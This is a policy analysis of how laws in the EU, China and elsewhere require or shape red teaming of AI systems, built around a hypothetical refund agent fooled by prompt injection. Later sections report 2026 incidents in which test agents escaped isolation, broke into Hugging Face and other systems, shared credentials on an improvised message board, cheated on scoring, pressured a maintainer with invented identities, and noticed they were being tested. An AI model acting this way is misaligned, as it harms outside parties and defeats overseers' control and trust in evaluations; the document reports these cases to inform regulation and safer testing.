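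If the bank's payment agent supports a critical function, the bank must test it at least once a year. Whether the red team also tests the agent depends on the approved scope and the chosen scenarios. Even if payments are in scope, the testers might trick a clerk into revealing a password and use it to send themselves money without ever messaging the agent. Mroczka and Piekutowski (2026), who evaluate the method, note that these tests can include sociotechnical as well as technical components.

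A bank that wants the agent attacked should therefore write that attack into a scenario. If the intelligence specialists find that criminals already use prompt injection against banks, the attack can be an ordinary scenario. Otherwise, the bank can use the one scenario reserved for speculative threats.

The agent stays in scope even if the bank rents the model. Under DORA, contracts for services that support critical functions must require the supplier to take part in threat-led tests. If a test could harm the supplier's other customers, several banks can arrange a pooled test, in which the supplier hires the outside testers. At least one scenario in the pooled test must include the supplier's underlying systems. Pooled testing could suit AI particularly well, because many banks rely on the same few model suppliers and would otherwise each have to ask for a separate test.

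### Whether the method suits attacks on models

A threat-led test would let the bank's testers examine the whole agent as it runs, with its payment tool, its permissions and the staff who oversee it. They would also have time to write attacks for this specific agent, since twelve weeks is three times the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice.

Keeping the test secret also helps. If a malicious email gets the agent to release a payment on a Monday, the replay will show whether anyone noticed by Friday, which a laboratory test can't do.

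The method is less suitable for measuring how often a model fails. A red team that needs only one payment has little reason to send the same email another 200 times and record the success rate. It may also stop looking once it finds a route that works, and miss the agent's other weaknesses.

Data poisoning is even less suited to these tests. The European Commission's rules forbid uncontrolled changes to the firm's data and systems and require testers to remove any backdoors they installed. A tester can delete a malicious program from a server, but the bank might have to retrain a model to remove what it learned from planted records. In the meantime, the model would be making decisions about real customers, so testers should try this kind of attack on a copy of the system.

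The three-year cycle is also slow for AI. The bank could replace its agent's model several times between tests, and each new model might respond differently to the same malicious email.

### Two meanings of "mandatory"

Suppose a software company that follows EN 304 223 sells an agent to the bank, and both companies tell customers that their security testing is mandatory. The software company may have had one engineer try 50 known attacks in an afternoon. The bank may have paid outside attackers for three months, with a public authority approving the scope and plan. Both companies are right, though the software company has this duty only because it chose to follow the standard.

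The customer would learn more by asking who could have rejected the test as inadequate. Perhaps nobody inside the software company could have. The authority overseeing the bank's test could have refused to approve the scope document or withheld the attestation. The bank's yearly tests fall between these two cases, because the bank chooses the method but its supervisor can later question the choice.

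### Cost, capacity and the supervisors' reply

A threat-led test is slow and expensive. A bank that used its full deadlines would need about 60 weeks: 26 to define the scope, 4 for threat intelligence, 12 for the attack, 10 for the joint review and 8 for the repair plan. That is more than a third of the three-year cycle, not counting the authority's approval time.

If the bank hires an outside red team, it also has to find a manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each. If all three worked full-time for the minimum period, the attack alone would take 36 person-weeks. Systemically important banks across Europe need such teams every three years, and banks that the EU classes as "significant" may use only external testers. An attack on live systems can also harm customers by crashing the systems or corrupting data.

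The EU's financial supervisory authorities drafted the rules in agreement with the European Central Bank. In its text, the European Commission acknowledges most of these problems. Because the tests are complex and risky, the rules restrict them to firms for which they are justified. Firms that share computer systems can take a joint test to save money. In exceptional circumstances, a firm can hire testers who do not meet all the criteria if it manages the added risk. Firms other than significant banks can use their own staff for two out of every three tests, with the authority's approval.

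The supervisors consider 12 weeks the minimum for a realistic attack that goes through every phase. They draw on experience with TIBER-EU, the earlier European testing framework on which the rules are based. Burgau and Pausewang (2024), writing from BaFin's perspective in *Simulating attacks to enhance security*, explain that the effort can be worthwhile because a single wrong setting or postponed update can let hackers manipulate a bank's payment flows.

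This reply is convincing for a bank whose failure would disrupt a national payment system, but it would not justify the same test for a retailer that risks losing $200 at a time. It is also weaker on capacity for AI testing. The skills the rules list for testers include social engineering and physical break-ins but nothing specific to AI, so a team could meet every criterion without ever having attacked a language model. Until more testers have both kinds of experience, a bank may get more from its AI specialists in the yearly tests, where they can attack a copy of the agent thousands of times and repeat the work whenever the model changes.

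## China's generative AI standard: test sizes and pass marks

DORA specifies who carries out test attacks on a bank and for how long, but it sets no pass mark. China's national standard for generative AI requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to contain none of 31 listed risks. An appendix specifies how many questions to write, how many to draw and how often to renew them. But the test mostly measures whether a model produces prohibited content, so a chatbot could pass without anyone having tried to hijack it.

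### From the Interim Measures to a national standard

China issued its Interim Measures for generative AI services in July 2023, and they took effect that August. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice, these services are generally chatbots and image generators open to the public, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by the pseudonymous contributor Bit Wise.

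Article 17 does not explain what the assessment should include. Technical Committee 260, which drafts China's cybersecurity standards, supplied the details in February 2024 in TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The figures people usually quote come from this document, which recommended ("should") a bank of 2,000 questions and required ("shall") samples of 1,000 and a pass rate of 90%. A provider that assessed itself also needed signatures from its legal representative and from the people responsible for the safety assessment and for its legal part.

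The national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has a higher status than this document and replaced its technical guidance. It has applied since 1 November 2025 and is available in English as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Some of the companies that have to pass the test helped draft the standard, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

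### How a recommended standard binds

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which a company can lawfully ignore. Companies must still meet the filing duty in the Interim Measures, however, and the standard's introduction lists supporting that filing as one of its purposes. Providers submit their test questions, list of blocked keywords and rules for labelling training data to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. A company that tested its model another way would have to convince officials who use the standard as their reference.

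Scholars have disagreed about how much power those officials have. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many companies merely register their assessments. Matt Sheehan argued that regulators treat registration more like licensing, because they withhold acceptance until a model satisfies them. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024, and their accounts of public chatbots support Sheehan. The company gives officials test accounts before launch, the officials or their contractors try the model, and the company may have to adjust it several times. A company never formally fails, but it can't launch until the CAC accepts the model.

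Meeting GB/T 45654-2025 gives a provider less assurance than following a European harmonised standard would, because the CAC can still reject the model after running its own tests. Providers had filed 346 services by the end of March 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The CAC does not publish how many attempts to file were unsuccessful.

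If the retailer opened a shopping chatbot in China using a rented model that the supplier had already filed, it could probably use a simpler registration, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a vendor's guide. It would probably need a full filing if it fine-tuned the model or ran an open-source one itself.

### What the test consists of

The 31 risks fall into five categories. Eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

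| Part of the test | Figure in GB/T 45654-2025 | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Main question bank | At least 2,000 questions, covering all 31 risks and every language and type of output that the service offers | Appendix B |
| Questions per risk | At least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two categories, and 20 for each of the other 14 | Appendix B |
| Sample | At least 1,000 questions for human marking and at least 1,000 for marking by software | Appendix B |
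| Pass rate | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks | Clause 5.2 |
| Questions the model should refuse | A bank of at least 500 and a sample of at least 300, with at least 95% refused | Appendix B |
| Questions the model should answer | A bank of at least 500 and a sample of at least 300, with no more than 5% refused | Appendix B |
| Renewal of the banks | At least once a month | Appendix B |

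The cap on refusals stops a provider from passing with a chatbot that avoids every difficult subject. The questions the chatbot should answer cover China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs", along with topics such as gender and health. A chatbot that refused to discuss Chinese history at all could fail.

Of the test sizes and pass marks, only the 90% pass rate is a "shall" requirement in the main text. The others are in Appendix B, which is for reference. The English translation puts "shall" beside the 2,000 questions, but the Chinese original, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), has no equivalent word there. A company with 1,500 questions could therefore argue that it meets the standard. The sample sizes and refusal percentages were requirements in TC260-003 but are now in this appendix. The main text still requires a model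 to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others, but sets no percentage.

### What a pass at 90% shows

When a test uses a sample of questions, a model that is slightly too weak can pass and one that is good enough can fail. Suppose three chatbots would give acceptable answers to 88%, 90% and 92% of a very large pool of questions. Each is tested on 1,000 questions drawn at random from that pool and needs at least 900 acceptable answers to pass.

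The number of acceptable answers follows a binomial distribution. For the chatbot with a true rate of 90%, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 9.5 answers, so it will usually score within two percentage points of 90%. The last column assumes that the human and software markers use separate random samples and would agree on every answer.

| True rate of acceptable answers | Chance of passing one sample | Chance of passing both samples |
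|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | Less than 0.1% |
| 90% | 53% | 28% |
| 92% | 99% | 98% |

A sample of 1,000 can therefore distinguish an 88% model from a 92% one quite reliably. The refusal test is less precise because it uses only 300 questions. A model that refuses 93% of the questions it should refuse, two points below the pass mark, would pass about one time in ten.

The calculation assumes that the provider takes the test once, but the provider runs the test itself and the standard does not limit how often it can draw a new sample. If the 88% chatbot took the one-sample test ten times, it would have about a one in four chance of passing at least once. The EU's rules for high-risk systems make repeated testing harder to hide because the technical file must include all test reports.

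A chatbot can also score well overall while failing every question on one risk. A bank of 2,000 questions might contain only 20 about endangering someone's physical or mental health, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of those. A chatbot that answered all ten dangerously would lose one percentage point. A separate pass mark for each risk would fix this, but the test would need many more questions on the rarer risks.

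### Prohibited content and resistance to attack

The Chinese word *ānquán* in the standard's title can mean either safety or security. The official English title uses "security", but CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the drafts and the final text, mostly chose "safety" because the standard deals mainly with unforeseen problems rather than deliberate sabotage. CSET wrote that the 2024 draft covered some cybersecurity concerns but mainly targeted content the Communist Party objects to.

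If the refund agent obeys the fake note from finance and replies "Your refund has been approved", the retailer loses $200. The reply would probably still count as an acceptable answer under the standard, because it contains no subversion, discrimination or pornography.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes the question bank as the standard's "red-teaming", in quotation marks. Bit Wise's explainer on the 2024 draft, *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, says it isn't red teaming, because the standard doesn't require testers to trick a model into an answer it has refused to give. For example, a user who is refused information about the Tiananmen Square protests might then ask for examples of foreign "misinformation" about them, and the question bank need not include that second request. Bit Wise is right. The question bank is a benchmark, even if some of its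 questions are hostile.

Clause 5.1 comes closer to adversarial testing. It suggests building a bank of questions that can make the model produce risky output, using it to improve the model, and testing again after updates. The bank could well include jailbreaks, but the clause offers it only as an example of what a provider might do.

The standard also has several security requirements that are mandatory for anyone claiming to follow it:

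- regular security audits of the code and development frameworks
- regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker can trigger
- continuous monitoring of inputs for injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks
- separation of the environment for training the model from the one that serves users.

The backdoor check is a security test, but the standard specifies no method or pass mark for it. Under Appendix B, assessors verify these measures mainly by reading documents. For injection attacks, they look for a detection plan and monitoring records, but they do not have to test the plan by sending the model an injection.

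Providers must also warn users that they will suspend anyone who keeps entering prohibited content. TC260-003 set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, while the 2025 standard lets each provider set its own. Suspensions could hinder someone trying one jailbreak after another, but they wouldn't stop a fraudster whose emails to the refund agent contain nothing prohibited.

### How the tests work in practice

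Providers could hire an outside agency to run the tests, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost nobody did. Officials often wanted more than the published figures. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, recommended 5,000 to 10,000 questions and a refusal rate of at least 97%. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article in which people familiar with the matter said the regulator required 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer.

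The CAC's own tests are less predictable than the standard, so a company that knows the published pass mark may still have to guess what officials want. Euronews (2024), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that officials ask models about political topics and President Xi Jinping. An employee of a company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* that a CAC team audited the company in its conference room. The company failed without a clear explanation, asked its peers for advice and passed on the second attempt, according to Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*.

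Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* reports that specialised agencies have started preparing chatbots for the test. This illustrates a common worry that fixed tests encourage developers to train models specifically to pass them.

*Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025) reports that researchers outside China find Chinese chatbots produce less violence and pornography and are less likely to steer people towards self-harm. But Sheehan told Woo that recent tests found them easier to jailbreak than American chatbots when users wrote in English. One might expect this pattern from a regime that tests answers to direct questions, though it doesn't prove that the tests caused either result, because providers also filter their training data and block sensitive outputs after the model produces them.

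The standard applies the 90% pass mark to a model's raw output, before any other processing. According to Woo, American researchers who ran Chinese models on their own computers found that much of the censorship disappeared. The downloaded versions may have differed from those the providers filed, but if they were the same, some providers may be getting through the process by using filters that the 90% test was supposed to exclude.

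### China's 2026 plans

TC260-003 told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy or modify itself, write malware, or help make biological or chemical weapons. It required no test for these frontier risks, and the 2025 national standard dropped the passage. A provider can therefore meet the national standard without assessing the risks that the American state laws and the EU's Code of Practice focus on.

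China is still adding to its AI standards. It had formulated nearly 200 key standards by August 2026, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). In November it was leading a proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI, which *世界初の生成AIガバナンス推進の国際標準 中国が先頭に立ち提案* (People's Daily Online, 2026) calls the world's first.

The plan most directly relevant to security testing is a new safety benchmark. In July, a research centre led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began recruiting companies and experts to build it, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the national standard. It will combine human oversight with stress testing and automated fuzzing, which feeds a system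 large numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. The benchmark's targets include data leaks and jailbreaks.

The planned benchmark could add some of the adversarial testing that the 2025 standard lacks. Its six announced dimensions are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, so it seems to extend testing more to jailbreaks than to self-copying AI or biological weapons. The centre presents the benchmark as a platform to support compliance. The CAC, not the ministry, decides on filings, so providers will have to take the new scores seriously if CAC officials start asking for them.

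## Whether naming the test works better than prescribing the process

Officials can check compliance with China's standard fairly easily, but its test would miss the fake note from finance. Under NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, the retailer could design a test that catches the note, or decide not to attack its agent at all. The evidence favours combining the two approaches, with a law that requires an adversarial test and a separate, frequently updated specification that sets out how to run it.

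### The case for each side

A named test is hard to skip. Birch, the imaginary developer, could defend running only a biology benchmark under California's rules but not under the EU's. Naming the test has this advantage even if the law doesn't specify how to run it.

Two other advantages that supporters claim for named tests, easy enforcement and comparable results, depend on how much the rule specifies. An inspector can see at once whether a red-team report exists, but not whether the testing was done well. Two companies' attack success rates are not comparable if one let its testers try each attack only once and the other allowed repeated attempts, as CAISI's experiments showed.

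Defenders of process rules reply that test methods quickly become outdated. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of hacking skill, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model. A law that named the old version would require companies to run a test on which the best models already get full marks. Risks also differ between systems, so a test designed for an agent that pays refunds would be of little use for a tool that only summarises documents.

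The last argument for process rules is that companies know their own systems best. They usually know more than a regulator, but they can still misjudge what they see. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity during a security test. Staff traced it to AI agents using an internal software store as a message board, and the on-call team advised that the test did not need to be stopped, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Two weeks later, agents in further runs of the test broke into another company's systems.

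### What the theory of regulation predicts

Regulators of food, chemicals and pollution have faced the same choice. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of a company's work they regulate. Its categories fit the different kinds of AI testing rules fairly well.

| Stage | Their term | Closest rule on AI testing | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Management-based | Process rule | Companies differ or their technology keeps changing, and results are costly to measure |
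| Acting | Technology-based | Named-test rule without a pass mark | Companies work in similar ways and their technology is stable |
| Output | Performance-based | Outcome rule, or a named test with a pass mark | The government can cheaply measure results, or something closely correlated with them |

In this theory, the best way to regulate depends on who can get the necessary information most easily. A regulator that prescribes one method for a varied industry will demand too much from some companies and too little from others. It can avoid this by prescribing a result, but then it has to measure the result. If it can do neither well, it may do better to require companies to make their own plans, because they know more about their operations. But a company that understands a danger may have no reason to pay to remove it or tell anyone about it, so the regulator has to make sure the plans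 serve the public and companies carry them out.

American meat inspection shows how this can work. Inspectors used to rely on looking at and smelling carcasses, a method known as "poke and sniff" that is poor at detecting microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring plants to identify the points in their process where they could control contamination, set a limit for each point and monitor it. Each plant chooses its own limits and methods, but inspectors can review the records and take their own samples. A plant that ships contaminated food is in violation even if its plan looked good.

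A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals was much weaker. According to Coglianese and Lazer, it required heavy users to write a plan for reducing their use and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but did not require them to follow the plan. A retailer that records prompt injection as a risk under NIST's framework and then does nothing about it is similar to a chemical user that writes a plan and does not follow it.

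Under the theory, process rules are the better choice for most uses of AI. Companies use AI for tasks as different as summarising documents and releasing payments, and they replace their models often. Results are also hard to measure. The relevant result is how well a system would withstand future attackers, but the obvious proxy, the share of test attacks that succeed, depends heavily on who writes the attacks.

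Frontier developers are a partial exception. There are few of them, they build similar models, and California and the EU worry about many of the same dangers. But their technology is far from stable. The theory would therefore support requiring all of them to run an adversarial test, but not listing the attacks in a statute.

A process rule can also name a test. After a 1984 accident at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, American regulators wrote new rules for companies that handle dangerous chemicals. The rules require a specific analysis of what could go wrong in each process and an audit every three years, but they let the company choose its own safeguards. Coglianese and Lazer still class these rules as management-based. A rule on AI could likewise require an adversarial test and let the company choose its defences.

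It is less clear how well management-based rules work. Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that such strategies can help, but that their effects are unlikely to be large or reliable enough to make these strategies the main means of environmental protection. There appears to be no comparable study of rules on AI testing, many of which took effect only in 2025 or later.

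### How much red teams differ

A rule that requires red teaming without defining it leaves many things undecided, including who does the testing. Majumdar and colleagues cite research showing that most in-house red teamers know little about language, law, history or ethics. Most testing takes place only in English, and most AI experts overlook attacks by insiders. A team with these gaps might never send the refund agent a malicious email in Spanish, or imitate an employee who knows how the finance department words its approvals.

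Companies also differ in what they do with the findings. Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming is only for show unless someone tracks the problems, fixes the important ones and checks that the fixes have not caused new problems. A rule that requires a test should therefore also require follow-up, as DORA does for banks.

Another choice is whether people or software do the testing. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes manual red teaming as slow, costly and inconsistent, and automated testing as faster and easier to repeat. One study it reviews found that software that writes new test prompts revealed substantially more unsafe behaviour than a fixed set of prompts did. Another, based on red teaming 100 generative AI products, found that automation increased coverage but that human oversight remained indispensable.

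The review supports combining automated and manual testing, which would suit the refund agent. A program could send it thousands of variations on the fake note overnight. A person might be more likely to think of a different trick, such as splitting a large claim into smaller ones.

Testers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Srivastava and colleagues caution that this rate describes a single session and may not be reproducible, so testers should repeat the exercise. They add that testing a banking chatbot requires attacks related to banking, and that comparing different applications by success rate alone can mislead.

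The marking can be wrong too. If software marks the answers and misses a third of the successful attacks, a true success rate of 9% will appear in the report as 6%. A specification that required companies to report a success rate but not to check the marking would reward them for using a poor marker.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a red team makes 300 attempts to get an unauthorised refund and none succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

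(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The team can therefore state with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. If the true rate were 1% or more, 300 clean attempts in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of clean attempts gives the approximate upper limit, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean attempts.

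A failure rate just under 1% may still be too high. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% would have a 22% chance of completing 300 attempts without a failure. A fraudster who sent it 1,000 emails could expect about five refunds, worth up to $1,000.

The attempts also have to be independent, which is hard to achieve. The team might have tried 30 wordings of only ten ideas. If the wording makes no difference to whether an idea works on the agent, the team has in effect made ten attempts, and the same formula gives an upper limit of 26%.

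Above all, the result applies only to attacks like the ones the team tried. A team that used 300 stock attacks has learned very little about attacks written for this particular agent. A rule that sets a minimum number of attempts should therefore also require new attacks. Otherwise, companies will produce precise figures about attacks that serious fraudsters wouldn't use.

### How the set-up changes the result

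The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, to measure how well AI models can hack. Unlike earlier AISI simulations, it had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

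Zero Energy tests what a model can do to a network, not whether a stranger can hijack the model, but the results of both kinds of test depend on the test conditions. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats. The right-hand column below is this report's interpretation.

| Condition in the test | Probable effect on the models' success |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' safeguards | Higher than in public use |
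| No person or AI system responded to the attack | Higher than against an active defence |
| AISI switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials | Higher |
| A router error let the models pose as machines inside the network | Higher |
| Nobody steered the models, and their budget and tools could have been better | Lower than with a skilled human attacker |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or leftover old systems | Unclear |

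The result is still informative because GPT-5.6 Sol failed where the newer models succeeded, but it would be hard to turn into a legal threshold. If a law barred the release of any model that could break into a hardened network, a developer would dispute the result because of the router error, and a regulator could reply that a larger budget would have made the models even more dangerous.

Test results also depend on the tester's budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. In an earlier 32-step simulation, AISI found that models kept getting further as it raised the amount of text they could process, up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text). A tester with a tenth of that budget could make the same model look much safer without misreporting anything.

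The choice of tasks can change the results just as much. Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones in one test suite. In another suite it averaged 59%. Even if these figures are accurate, a developer could choose to report a flattering one. A rule that requires test results should also require developers to report the budget, the tools, the safeguards and the difficulty of the tasks.

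### When the test itself does harm

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. It reduced their safeguards so that the results would reflect their full abilities, and ran them on isolated virtual computers. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that were stuck found a way onto the internet, looked for solutions there and broke into Hugging Face. They shared passwords and techniques on an improvised message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

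The main intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. Its customers' data was unaffected, but the agents had obtained credentials and some private data from Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

AISI, a government tester, had a similar problem that month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on several models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, and the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, and in some runs an error in the instructions made the task look impossible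 to complete within the permitted limits.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and the incidents less serious than four earlier ones in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems.

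Those four incidents happened because an outside partner that built the tests mistakenly left them connected to the internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four because it overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. A duty to report testing incidents will therefore work only if companies keep complete records of their tests and search them properly.

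All of this is a reason to contain dangerous tests rather than abandon them. Without such tests, the public might be the first to discover what a model can do. Ordinary red teaming is also much less risky. A team that attacks the refund agent while it is connected to a dummy payment account is unlikely to harm anyone.

A rule that requires developers to test hacking skills at full strength should also set conditions for the test environment. After its incident, AISI decided that testers must justify internet access each time, software should monitor each test as it runs, and staff should check that the tasks are solvable. In October, US agencies led by the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance on securing test environments and recommended independent testing, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier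 AI systems* (2026).

### Whether a model recognises a test

A named test could also mislead regulators if models behave differently when they detect a test. A model that was careful only during tests would pass. A model might also do things in a test that it would avoid in real life, because it mistakes the test for a game.

The incidents of 2026 give mixed evidence. In the AISI exercise, the agent explicitly considered whether its environment was real, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI was not certain what the agent had concluded at each point.

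In Anthropic's four break-ins, the instructions told the models that they were in a simulation. Researchers then edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. So a mistaken belief in the simulation does not fully explain the behaviour, at least in that case.

OpenAI's agents knew about the test and tried to work out how it was scored. Most had already got the correct answer by cheating. But some had read the published description of ExploitGym, which stated that the scoring also checked whether the solver had used the intended method. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days, in many cases to satisfy that check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

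The evidence comes from a few unusual tests, so it doesn't show how often awareness of being tested distorts results. But it suggests that a fixed, published test is a poor choice for capable models, because they can read about it. Testers should use realistic settings, vary them, and compare the results with the model's behavior in actual use. As a similar safeguard, DORA keeps the test secret from the staff defending a bank.

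### Requiring a test and updating the method

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. Participants ranked specifications for "top-tier AI security red-teaming" second for cost-effectiveness, but outside the top ten for importance. The specifications would set standards and methods for red teaming as demanding as attacks from the adversaries it imitates, and would cover both the AI system and its supporting infrastructure.

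Three of the paper's writers work for Irregular, which would profit if more companies had to buy such tests. The paper discloses this, and RAND, a research organisation, had independent reviewers check whether commercial interests had influenced the recommendations. The proposal is sensible, but the companies that sell the tests shouldn't have the final say on what the specification requires.

A specification could be combined with a legal duty by putting each decision where someone can change it at the right speed.

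| Document | What it would settle | How often it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Who must run an adversarial test, when, and who can reject it as inadequate | Rarely |
| Published specification | Which attackers to imitate, the minimum effort, the need for new attacks, containment, and what to report | At least once a year |
| Confidential test plan | The actual attacks and the systems they target | For every test |

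The EU comes closest to this for the most capable models. Article 55 contains the duty, and the voluntary Code of Practice contains most of the method. For other systems, the duty could depend on what the system can do, so that it covers the refund agent but not the summarising tool.

The main difficulty would be revising the specification quickly enough. The international standard on red teaming, for example, is still unfinished. A public testing body such as CAISI or AISI could revise a specification faster, because it runs tests itself and sees which methods have stopped working. Even a yearly revision might be too slow for the most capable models, since AISI took five months to build Zero Energy and these models beat it the first time they tried. The specification should therefore require attacks that reflect current methods, rather than list the methods.

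Companies might also train their systems to pass a published test. Keeping the attacks confidential and having outsiders write some of them would reduce this problem. Smaller companies would object to the cost, which is a good reason to let them use automated tools for most of the work and to reserve long exercises for systems that could do serious damage.

The specification should start by requiring companies to report the success rate of attacks, along with the number of attempts, the budget and the conditions, rather than by setting a pass mark. It should also let the regulator repeat a sample of the tests, much as meat inspectors take their own samples. China's 90% threshold is workable because the questions are direct and the marking is mostly about content, but the success rate of an attack depends too much on the attacker and the set-up. After a few years of reports that use the same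 method, the regulator could judge whether a pass mark would be meaningful.

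## How to decide and record whether to red team when the rules leave it open

Most current rules let the organisation choose which test to use, so someone has to decide and may have to defend the decision later. Suppose a medium-sized European bank wants to use the refund agent, which it built itself around a rented model. Customers email the agent about duplicate charges and disputed fees, and it can refund up to €200 without approval. AI agents that deal with consumers are already common enough that the EU's banking authority monitors how banks adopt them (EBA, 2025).

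### Which duties fall on the bank

Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the bank is both the provider and the deployer of the agent because it built the agent for its own use. The supplier is the provider of the model.

| Rule | Who has the duty here | What it requires | Does it make the bank red team the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | The model supplier, if its model has systemic risk | Adversarial testing of the model | No |
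| AI Act, high-risk rules | Nobody, while the agent only handles refunds | Nothing yet | No |
| AI Act, transparency | The bank | Customers can tell that they are dealing with AI | No |
| DORA, general testing | The bank | A testing programme based on risk, with yearly tests of systems that support critical or important functions | No, it leaves the choice of test open |

The high-risk rules would apply if the bank let the agent help decide who gets a loan. The bank could not always avoid them by buying a finished system, because under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market takes on the provider's duties.

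The bank can't pass its DORA duties to the supplier either, because the European Union regulation keeps financial firms "fully responsible" for compliance when they rent technology. This bank is too small for threat-led penetration testing, and it has concluded that small refunds are not a critical or important function. If it had concluded otherwise, DORA would require the yearly tests but would not specify which test to run, as Austria's financial supervisor confirms in FMA's *DORA*.

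The choice still has to serve the law's purpose. Article 24, reproduced in Advisera's *Full Text of DORA Regulation*, lists identifying "weaknesses, deficiencies and gaps" as one aim of testing. A questionnaire about the agent would be poor evidence that the bank had looked for prompt injection.

BaFin's guidance comes closest to an answer. It ties its suggested attack tests to how critical the system is, and recommends that firms develop their own tests for each use of generative AI. Its case study of an assistant that helps staff write emails and presentations lists red teaming as a possible measure. The refund agent takes instructions from strangers and pays out money, so the case for red teaming it is stronger. But BaFin presents these measures only as examples, so the bank still has to decide whether to red team.

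### What to find out before paying for a test

The bank should start with what the agent can do and access. If the payment software enforces the €200 limit, no email can get the agent to pay more. If the limit is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, an attacker might get it to pay €20,000. Similarly, an agent that can open only the sender's account is much less dangerous than one that can search all customer records.

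The next consideration is who can send the agent input. Anyone with an email address can write to this agent, and attachments give them more places to hide instructions. Restricting it to messages sent from inside the bank's app would exclude most strangers, though a criminal with a stolen login could still send it messages.

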